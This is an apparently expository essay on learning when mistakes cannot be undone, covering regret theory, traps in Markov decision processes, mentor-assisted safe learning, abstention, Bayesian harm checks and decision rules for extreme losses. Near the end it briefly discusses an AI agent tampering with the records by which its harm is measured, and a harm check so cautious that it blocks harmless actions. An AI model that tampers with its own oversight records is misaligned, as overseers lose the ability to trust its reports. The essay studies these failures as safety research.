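The learner easily meets the Hedge guarantee while losing as much as anyone could, because the guarantee compares its losses only with what the alternatives would lose in the same bad room.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves that an adversary can cause this problem for any learner. Every learner has some action y that it takes first with positive probability p. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the first action was y, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's external regret is then zero, but its policy regret grows in proportion to pT, where T is the number of rounds. When there are two actions, the adversary can make p at least ½ by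 choosing the learner's most likely first action as y.

Arora and colleagues describe external regret against an opponent who reacts as a comparison with an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to what the learner did while the learner secretly does something else. A learner could even reduce its external regret by repeating an action that causes every option to lose 1 in the next round. Its regret would stop growing only because it had learned "how to make its competitors look bad".

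*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with low policy regret also has low external regret. The two can conflict. Suppose a farmer shares a river with a neighbour who does each day what the farmer did the day before. If both restrain themselves, the farmer loses 0.25 a day. Taking extra water lowers the farmer's loss by 0.25 that day, but the neighbour then takes extra the next day, which raises the farmer's loss by 0.75.

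A farmer who shows restraint for 1,000 days loses 250, the smallest loss possible under any fixed policy, so policy regret is zero. External regret is 250, because the farmer would have lost nothing by taking extra every day if the neighbour had carried on as before. A farmer who always takes extra has no external regret but a policy regret of about 500. A farmer who minimised external regret would therefore choose the worse policy.

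A learner can still keep policy regret low if the effects of its actions wear off. Arora and colleagues consider losses that depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds and treats the block's average loss as a single result, so earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each block. With two actions, m = 10 and a million rounds, a standard bandit algorithm run on blocks of 350 rounds has policy regret of at most about 87,000, or 0.09 a round. The effect of going through a door never wears off, so m would be as large as T and each block would have to be longer than the whole game.

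*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, compares the best achievable rates of policy regret. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds is on the order of 1,000 if losses don't respond to the learner's past actions, 10,000 if they respond to a limited number of recent actions, and a million if they may respond to the whole past. Research on policy regret still relies on the assumption that opponents have limited memory. For example, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents who respond only to the learner's last m policies.

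### Assumptions that exclude traps

Many theorems assume that the learner can start again, which rules out traps. A chess program that loses a game can play another. If the learner in the two-door problem returned to the doors after every 100 rounds, a wrong first choice would add 100 to its regret only once. Expected regret would then be at most 50, even over a million rounds.

Bandit problems exclude traps differently, by assuming that an action has no effect on later rounds.

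A weaker assumption allows lasting effects but requires a way back. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the learner is always in one of several states, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the action. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get back by the *diameter*, D. For each pair of states, they take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average, and D is the longest of these travel times. With S states and A actions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most

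34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ)).

The diameter D multiplies the whole limit on regret, because exploring may take the learner to a bad state from which it needs up to D rounds on average to return. In the two-door problem the learner cannot get from the bad room to the good one, so D is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

A large but finite diameter also weakens the guarantee. With ten states, five actions, a diameter of 20 and a confidence of 99 per cent, the limit on regret after a trillion rounds is about 0.09 a round. With a diameter of 2,000 it is 8.6 a round, although no policy could lose more than 1. Part of this weakness comes from the proof, but Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is a problem in which expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). If D is as large as T/(SA), that equals 0.015T. So for a useful guarantee, the learner needs to know that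 recovery from any mistake is quick compared with the time available, not just that it is eventually possible.

Suppose the bad room has an exit that works once in 1,000 rounds on average. Over a million rounds, a learner who picks the wrong door loses about 1,000 in total, or 0.001 a round. Over 100 rounds, the learner has a 90 per cent chance of never getting out, so the exit makes little difference.

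Later work relaxes the assumption without removing it. *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity that measures how much the starting state matters to someone who follows the best policy. This allows some states that the learner can never return to, as long as it cannot get stuck in them. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that even these harmless states slow learning down. An action that has never led anywhere new might still lead to a much better state once in a million tries. Unless the learner knows something in advance about how much such a state could be worth, no efficient algorithm can achieve the logarithmic regret that is possible when the diameter is finite. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) again includes the diameter among its assumptions.

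The assumption takes another form in more general environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a learner that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They prove that its average regret approaches zero if the environment is recoverable, which means roughly that past mistakes eventually stop limiting what the learner can achieve, and they call this assumption unavoidable. In the two-door problem, a learner of this kind that starts with equal probabilities goes through the wrong door half the time and finds out which world it is in too late to use that knowledge.

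Many mathematical methods still work tolerably when their assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, a method that assumes bell-shaped noise often does only a little worse when the noise has another shape. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that a method that assumes every mistake is reversible may instead fail catastrophically, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid catastrophes.

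### The danger of exploring

If traps make low regret impossible, one might require *asymptotic optimality*, a weaker standard. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from its current position. The standard ignores what the agent could have achieved from the start, so a learner in the bad room, where nothing better is available, meets it immediately. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, doubt that it is a good standard, since an agent can satisfy a version of it by walking into traps.

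Worse, Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents can hardly avoid the traps. If no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. They call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot that had lost all means of self-destruction would have lost most of its other abilities too.

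The proof starts with an agent that has tried an action ten times and doesn't intend to try it again. One possible environment is indistinguishable from the real one until the eleventh attempt, which brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would remain far from optimal there, and so would fail the standard, which covers every computable environment. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt and to sequences of actions. Therefore, if the agent keeps having the opportunity to do something, it must do it infinitely often.

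Some of those things are dangerous. If one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. With infinitely many attempts, the chance of survival is zero.

The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and an agent can explore more and more rarely. If it tries the dangerous action only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it will make 12 attempts in a trillion rounds and have a 99 per cent chance of surviving them. But it has to test every other action in the same way. If 1,000 actions carry independent risks of this size, its chance of surviving the trillion rounds is about 1 in 160,000.

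One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing something wonderful. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would eventually jump to find out.

### The danger of never exploring

An agent that avoids experiments can go wrong in the opposite way. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by a prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that for any computable policy, however bad, some prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold. This dogmatic prior, as they call it, puts nearly all its weight on the hypothesis that deviating from the policy leads to a hell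 with no rewards.

Suppose an agent's habit earns 0.02 a round, and the alternative would earn 1 a round forever. The agent assigns 99 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the alternative leads to hell. By its own estimate, switching is worth at most 0.01 a round, so it keeps to the habit. Both hypotheses predict the same results from the habit, so nothing it observes ever changes the 99 per cent. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly but, because of a dogmatic prior, gets only a third of them right, fewer than it would by guessing at random.

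As long as the agent keeps to its habit, its forecasts are exactly those of the true hypothesis. Its log regret against that hypothesis is therefore zero, but its policy regret is 0.98 a round. The belief about hell is false and extremely harmful, yet it never produces a wrong forecast about anything the agent observes, so holding it doesn't violate a regret guarantee for the agent's forecasts.

A less extreme prior can also stop an agent from exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always earns ½ and one that earns nothing until some unknown round, then earns 1 every round afterwards. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this round never comes, and it discounts future rewards by 10 per cent a round. At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying, because one attempt has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.50 for never trying. If an attempt in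 round 100 fails, the agent becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never earn anything. Another attempt is now worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops for good. If the action starts to earn 1 in round 101, the agent never finds out and loses half a point every round from then on.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests making such agents explore, for instance by having them act on randomly picked hypotheses, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues propose. But Cohen and colleagues identify this method as one of three that lead to destruction or incapacity. They think an agent can reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

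No rule for exploring can resolve the dilemma by itself. An agent that wrongly fears a harmless door can have had the same experiences as one that rightly fears a deadly door. If so, any rule that sends the first agent through its door also sends the second. The agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor who already knows which actions are safe. Without one, its choice depends on its prior, and regret guarantees were supposed to avoid the need to justify a prior.

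Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on that prior. They score agents by average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. If the prior gives a weight of 0.999 to a world where the left door leads to heaven and the right door leads to hell, any agent that goes left scores above 0.999 and any agent that goes right scores below 0.001. If the prior gives that weight to a world with the doors swapped, the scores are reversed.

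### Decisions without a second try

In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who work on AI safety, argue that long-run guarantees don't help with the decisions they care about most. One reason is lock-in. The guarantees assume that people can keep trying different strategies, but some events permanently close off the alternatives. The other reason is missing feedback. Someone who wants to know whether a change to an advanced AI system will prevent a catastrophe can observe only proxies, such as the system's behaviour in tests. A guarantee about the proxies applies to the catastrophe only if one assumes that success on the proxies means success in preventing it.

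The two problems are separate. In the two-door case, the learner gets perfect feedback but too late to use it. The agent with the dogmatic prior can change course at any time but never sees a result that would make it do so.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also think that a method's good record can justify extending it to new cases only if there is reason to believe that whatever made it work before still applies in those cases. Trusting one's gut may work well for judging character but poorly for picking shares, and psychology gives a rough explanation of the difference. Defending that explanation by citing the record of one's own reasoning would raise the same question, so they conclude that the justification has to end in principles that don't rest on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

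One reply is that many large decisions can be split into smaller ones with visible results. A health service, for example, can vaccinate 50 million people in stages. If 1,000 volunteers have received a new vaccine without a serious reaction, the service can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious reactions is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, vaccinating everyone immediately would harm about 150,000 people, while vaccinating another 100,000 first would produce about 300 serious reactions, and the service could then stop. If none of the 100,000 has a serious reaction, the service can be equally confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or at most about 1,500 cases among the 50 million.

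This reply works for the vaccine. The service makes thousands of forecasts about individual patients, sees the results within weeks and can change course, so a regret guarantee for its forecasting method is relevant to the large decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton were writing about shaping the long-term future, and their argument would be too strong if applied to every high-stakes decision.

But the reply depends on features of the vaccine that other decisions lack. The harm has to appear before the next stage begins, and a reaction that takes 20 years to develop would appear too late. The harm also can't spread from one patient to others, or stopping the programme wouldn't stop it. If the vaccine contained a live virus that could pass from person to person and become dangerous, vaccinating the first volunteer might already be irreversible.

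Splitting a decision into smaller ones can also hide a mistake that cannot be undone. A fishing fleet that catches 5 per cent more every year may do well each year until the stock is too small to recover. If the fleet compares each year's earnings with what a different catch would have earned that same year, it is measuring external regret, which leaves out the damage to later years. The damage appears only in a comparison with a fleet that fished less from the beginning.

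Even when most parts of a decision can be observed, one unobserved part can account for most of the uncertainty about the result. Suppose a disaster requires five things to go wrong in sequence. Long experience shows that each of the first four has a probability of 0.1, given the ones before it. Nobody has ever seen the fifth tested, and informed people put its probability anywhere from 0.001 to 1. The probability of the disaster is then between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. Better forecasts of the first four steps can't narrow that thousandfold range, because all of it comes from the fifth.

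## Learning with help, abstention and caution

Since 2019 several researchers have proved guarantees against traps for learners that receive information from outside their own trials. The quantity these theorems must bound depends on how one counts regret when the learner cannot recover from a single failure.

### When payoffs multiply

Suppose the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is then the product of the payoffs, not their sum. The table compares three learners whose payoff in round t falls short of 1 by a shrinking amount.

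| Shortfall in round t | Average shortfall over 10,000 rounds | Survival after 10,000 rounds | Survival after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/√t | 0.002 | 2 in a billion | less than 1 in 10⁸⁶ |
| 0.1/t | 0.0001 | 37% | 24% |
| 0.1/t² | 0.00002 | 84% | 84% |

All three learners have vanishing average regret against a perfectly safe alternative, but only the last has a positive chance of surviving forever. When the shortfalls are small, the probability of survival is close to e^(−total shortfall), much as a gambler's wealth relative to an expert's was e^(−regret). This probability therefore stays above zero in the long run only if the total shortfall is finite. The 0.1/t learner's total grows only logarithmically, but it grows without limit, so that learner is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

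So total regret must be bounded, and the bound must be small. Regret that levels off at a total of 6.9 is bounded, but it leaves only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose payoffs multiply in this way. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The learner never sees its payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

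This aim is stricter than that of earlier work on multiplied payoffs. The paper points out that a regret bound for the geometric mean of the payoffs only ensures that the average chance of catastrophe per round goes to zero. For example, the 0.1/√t learner has a geometric mean of 0.998 over 10,000 rounds.

To learn from a limited number of answers, the learner must apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor would do for a similar input increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a fixed number. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.0001 apart, the extra risk is at most 1 in 10,000.

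Plaut and colleagues prove that a perfectly safe mentor and this transfer assumption are not enough to prevent catastrophe. For any learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems that meet both conditions in which the learner's chance of catastrophe approaches 1. Their proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other's risk rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking the transfer assumption. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

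Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess in them and is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the learner about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The learner can do much better if it starts with a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. For instance, if the mentor operates whenever a certain measurement exceeds some threshold, the learner only has to find the threshold. The set must be simple enough for ordinary online learning. When an adversary may choose the inputs, the set must have a finite *Littlestone dimension* d, which means that a learner that sees the right answer after every round can limit its mistakes to d. Threshold rules have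 an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always pick a measurement between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". But they meet a weaker condition, a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many inputs the rules can label in every possible way. That is enough if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

The algorithm runs Hedge on the policies, updating the weights only in randomly chosen rounds in which it asks the mentor. It also asks whenever the input is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never shown it the intended action on a nearby input. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each one. If a single measurement describes the input, over a million rounds regret is on the order of 0.01 and the learner asks about 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

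Regret can't shrink during a run if the mentor is perfectly safe. But a learner that plans for a longer run has less regret, because it is stricter from the first round about what it counts as familiar.

The guarantee is still only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe each round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million rounds, and a learner with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. They also show that some assumption like transfer is necessary. Without one, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and no learner that rarely asks for help can avoid every mistake, even with a simple set of policies.

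### From survival to reward

A learner may need to gain reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure policy regret relative to the mentor.

Their proof converts an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps. Suppose there are 1,000 possible policies, one of which is the mentor's. A learner that sees the mentor's action after every round, and follows the majority vote of the policies that match every action so far, makes at most nine mistakes.

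1. The learner asks in a random tenth of the rounds instead of all of them. It takes about ten times as long to correct itself, so the limit on expected mistakes rises to 90.

2. The learner also asks whenever the current state is more than 0.0001 away from every state in which the mentor has shown it the intended action. If L is 1, each remaining mistake adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the total risk, which is then at most 0.009.

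3. Plaut and colleagues replace the risk of catastrophe with the amount by which a mistake changes the probabilities of the next state. In any later round, the learner's chance of being in a given group of states then differs from the mentor's by at most 0.9 percentage points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this reduces the learner's total reward over a million rounds by at most 9,000. The mistaken actions themselves cost at most another 90.

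The last step is to split regret into two parts. *Action-based* regret compares the learner's actions with what the mentor would have done in the same states, much as external regret does. *State-based* regret compares the states the learner and mentor have reached. For a learner behind the wrong door, nearly all the regret is state-based.

Total regret still grows with the number of rounds, so this guarantees only that average regret vanishes. But the bound that matters for traps is the one that keeps the learner's chances within 0.009 of the mentor's, and by the theorem it approaches zero as T grows. This result requires the mentor's policy to be in the set. Without a policy that predicts the mentor perfectly, the usual regret of order √T is too large for the last step to work.

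The learner may have to ask a very large number of questions. In the example, it asks 100,000 random questions. If a single measurement between 0 and 1 describes the state, the familiarity rule adds on the order of 20,000 more. With three such measurements, the rule could require about 2 trillion, far more than the number of rounds, so the learner might have to ask in almost every round. The next table uses Plaut and colleagues' settings for balancing questions against mistakes, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

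| Measurements describing the state | Share of rounds with a question, after a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Average regret follows the same formula, so the theorem has no practical use with ten measurements. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

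The learner must also judge similarity correctly. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a learner that compares only sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would not count those two cases as similar, and that the learner needs only the distances between states, not the description itself. Someone still has to supply those distances, however, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem in machine learning.

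In these results, the learner relies on the mentor's demonstrations instead of trial and error. It also needs a valid measure of similarity and a set of policies that includes the mentor's. The learner can't use near misses. Plaut and colleagues note that their model does not capture, for example, a person who becomes more careful with food after a bad but non-fatal case of food poisoning.

### Declining to act

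A learner without a mentor may be able to abstain instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that chooses in each round between abstaining, which always yields zero, and following an existing policy, which yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. Since the learner never has to take a risk, the impossibility proof for unbounded losses doesn't apply.

Liaw and Plaut assume that the existing policy does well on one familiar input and that its results change by at most L for each unit of distance from that input. If L is 1, acting on an input 10 units away can lose at most 10. The loss is unbounded only because inputs may be arbitrarily far away.

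Even so, the learner has to take distance into account from the start. If inputs are so heavy-tailed that their average distance is infinite, a learner that acts in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every option once. But caution can't help if every input is very far away. Suppose all of them are at a distance of T. In one world, acting always earns 1, so a learner that never acts has a regret of T. In another, a single attempt loses LT − 1. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart without trying, so no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret in both.

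For cases in between, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar case, which in effect restores the missing upper limit on losses. Over a million rounds this distance is 13.8, so if L is 1, no single loss can be much more than 14, apart from random noise in the results. Within that distance, the algorithm divides the inputs into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful.

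Average regret then approaches zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but slowly. With one measurement and the constants set to 1, the main term of the regret bound is still 1.9 a round after a million rounds, whereas a learner that always abstained would have a regret of at most 1 a round. The main term falls below 0.1 only after several hundred billion rounds. A further term covers opportunities missed outside the radius. If the share of inputs beyond distance r is 1/r, the learner still passes up about 7 per cent of rounds after a million and 4 per cent after a trillion.

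This guarantee also falls short of the standard that multiplied payoffs require. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given number of rounds, T. A loss of a million is ruinous over a million rounds but negligible over a trillion. More rounds can't make up for a death or a trap, so the result applies to very large losses that later gains can offset.

The learner doesn't need dangerous trials because it already knows of a safe alternative, a region where acting is beneficial, and how quickly results can worsen outside that region. A safe alternative isn't always available. A pilot in flight, for example, can't abstain.

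### Learning more than the adviser knows

In the results on mentors, the learner does nearly as well as the mentor but has no guarantee of doing better. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a bound on regret against the best policy, even if the mentor, here called the advisor, is often a poor guide. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take the best long-term action with a probability above some level ε. When no action leads to a trap, an advisor that chooses at random can meet both conditions.

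The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. As in the method of Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, the learner acts on one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the adviser would never take that action in that state. If one does, the learner delegates the choice and watches what the adviser does.

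If every hypothesis on the learner's list implies that the adviser sometimes takes an action, the learner can take that action without help. The action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the adviser never enters traps. The learner drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set level, so it runs a small risk of dropping the true one. In the two-door problem, if the adviser's choice differs between the two worlds, a single delegation reveals the safe door.

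The horizon H is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the learner. Kosoy's upper bound on average regret shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long divides the bound by ten and requires only about ten times as many delegations. The number of delegations grows much more slowly than the number of questions in the infinite state spaces that Plaut and colleagues consider.

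But the limit rises steeply with the number of hypotheses. Doubling their number requires a horizon at least 64 times as long to keep the same limit on average regret. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and five actions, the adviser acts optimally a tenth of the time, and an ordinary mistake loses about ten rounds' reward. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the limit on average regret falls to 0.1 only when the horizon is about 4 trillion rounds. The proof may give a higher limit than necessary, and Kosoy expects other kinds of bound are possible.

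### Advisers who make mistakes

An adviser who never enters a trap may be hard to find. In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy allows an adviser who favours better actions but takes every action with some positive probability. A reader objected that this adviser would sometimes fall into the trap, and Kosoy agreed that the probability of this is positive.

The theorem still holds because it requires the adviser to be more reliable when the horizon is longer. Another commenter calculates that over a horizon of t rounds the learner delegates about t^(2/3) times, and that the expected loss from each delegation shrinks as the adviser becomes more reliable. The total loss approaches zero only if the adviser's reliability grows faster than t^(2/3).

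Over a million rounds, this means about 10,000 delegations. If the adviser has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering a trap each time, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Over a billion rounds, there would be a million delegations and disaster would be almost certain. The adviser would have to be 100 times more careful to keep the risk at 10 per cent. People don't become that much more careful because a project lasts longer, so the reply preserves the theorem but doesn't answer the practical objection. Kosoy acknowledges in the post that its assumption about the adviser is unrealistically strong.

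The post also explains that some such assumption is needed because, in cases like the two doors, the adviser must in some sense know which world is real. If the adviser has only beliefs about the world, under suitable conditions the learner eventually does about as well as those beliefs allow.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also deals with fallible experts. It gives a regret bound for a learner that pays for experts' answers while learning how to correct them. This could reduce the harm from an expert who repeats the same error, but the learner has to experience the error before it can learn the correction, which is too late if the first error is fatal.

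*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) comes closer to the guarantee needed when there are traps. Its learner's regret against a demonstrator who may be wrong stays bounded however many rounds are played. But the learner may give several responses to each question and is credited with the best one. With only one response, the worst-case regret bound again grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Extra attempts help when someone can discard the bad ones, as with proposed solutions to a mathematical problem, but not when the learner must commit to one action, such as going through one of two doors.

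### Acting on a cautious theory

Instead of asking for help, a learner could refuse any action that is dangerous according to a plausible theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose this as a check on the actions of AI systems. They assume that one of the learner's theories is correct, but the learner doesn't know which. Suppose there are ten equally credible theories. According to nine of them an action is harmless, and according to the tenth it has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm. The average estimate is 5 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth theory is correct. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct theory's estimate is among the ten.

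Some theories are much less credible than others, and considering all of them would rule out almost every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore use Bayesian probabilities to decide which theories to keep. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. From then on, the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm never underestimates the true risk, so the learner can rely on it. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to reach that point.

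Without independence, the true theory may never become the most probable, but it's unlikely to become very improbable. Suppose its prior probability is 1 in 1,000, so the inverse of its probability starts at 1,000. If the observations come from this theory, the inverse doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1 per cent. A learner that always considers every theory with a probability above 1 in 100,000 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never dropping the true one. As long as the true theory is included, the highest estimate of harm among the theories considered is at least as high as the real risk.

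This result is closely related to the mixture's regret guarantee but needs stronger assumptions. The mixture's log regret against a theory is the logarithm of the ratio of that theory's current probability to its prior, and the guarantee holds because no probability can exceed 1. To limit harm, the learner also needs the true theory's probability not to fall too far, which means regret against it must not become too negative. That holds only with high probability, and only if the observations come from a theory on the list. The harm bound therefore lacks the freedom from assumptions that made regret guarantees attractive as a reply to Hume.

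The learner also needs a definition of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when harm is *recorded*. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no observation favours either. Bengio and colleagues note that a cautious enough learner could still avoid ever starting to tamper with the records, if one of the theories it keeps counts tampering as harm.

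They test the method on a simulated bandit with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level destroys the agent. The agent has at most 25 rounds and starts with a list of theories about the rewards, one of which is true. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A very low probability cut-off for theories blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. A very high cut-off blocked almost nothing, and the agent often died early. With a cut-off in between, the method did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian estimate, which averages the risk over all the theories.

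Even a check that used the true theory led to a fairly high death rate when it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent risk of death. If all 25 actions carried that risk, the agent would have a 93 per cent chance of dying. So limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 actions, an agent can accept a risk of only about 1 in a million per action.

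Such a strict limit makes it easy for an implausible theory to block an action. If one of Steinhardt's slightly longer programs needed 16 extra bits to predict a disaster, it would be about 65,000 times less likely than the leading theory, but it could still block the action under a cut-off of 1 in 100,000. Like the agent with the dogmatic prior, the learner would then never see evidence against the prediction.

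Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could reduce it by demonstrating harmless behaviour. A demonstration is evidence against theories that predicted harm from that action, but someone must first be willing to take the action.

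## Decision rules for extreme losses

People sometimes have to make a choice only once, with no mentor to ask and no chance to correct a mistake later. Even with good probabilities, they need a rule for turning probabilities and losses into a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which disagree most when a possible loss is extreme.

### Five rules on one table

Suppose a water company has a new treatment process with a 0.002 probability of being harmful. The company can launch the process across a city, pilot it in one district, or hold it back and keep paying for the old one. The table gives the losses in thousands of pounds and, in the last row, the option each rule selects.

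| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 920 | 200 |
| Pilot | 2 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 | 20 | 21.6 |
| Hold | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Choice | | | Launch | Hold | Pilot | Pilot |

Launch has the lowest expected loss, but only narrowly. Pilot's would be lower if the probability of harm were above 0.0022, so a small error in the forecast could change the choice. But a small error would add little to the expected loss: if the true probability is 0.0025, Launch's expected loss is only about 0.26 higher than Pilot's, compared with 16 higher if the true probability is 0.02.

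Maximin ranks options only by their worst loss. It maximises the minimum payoff, which for losses means minimising the maximum. Hold can never lose more than 80, so maximin selects it.

Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in each state is its shortfall from the best option in that state, which is Launch if the process is safe and Hold if it is harmful. Launch has a regret of 0 if the process is safe and 920 if it is harmful, Pilot has 2 and 20, and Hold has 80 and 0, so the rule chooses Pilot. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two make the same choice only in special cases.

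Conditional value at risk is the average loss across the worst cases, here set at the worst 1 per cent. The harmful state has a probability of 0.2 per cent, so it makes up a fifth of that 1 per cent, and the safe state makes up the rest. For Pilot, the average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6.

The fifth rule, a probability cap, limits the chance of losing more than a stated amount. A cap only excludes options, so the company needs a way to choose among the rest. Suppose it picks the option that loses least if the process is safe. If the chance of losing more than 500 is capped at 0.1 per cent, Launch is excluded and the company picks Pilot. If the cap is 1 per cent, all three options are allowed and it picks Launch.

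### Multiplying the harm by 1,000

Now suppose the harmful losses of Launch and Pilot are 1,000 times larger. Launch could lose £1 billion.

| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Largest regret | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 999,920 | 200,000 |
| Pilot | 2 | 100,000 | 202 | 99,920 | 20,002 |
| Hold | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

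Hold is now best on every measure in the table and still has the smallest worst loss. It is also the only option that passes the 0.1 per cent cap. But all three options still pass the 1 per cent cap, so a company that uses the 1 per cent cap will launch.

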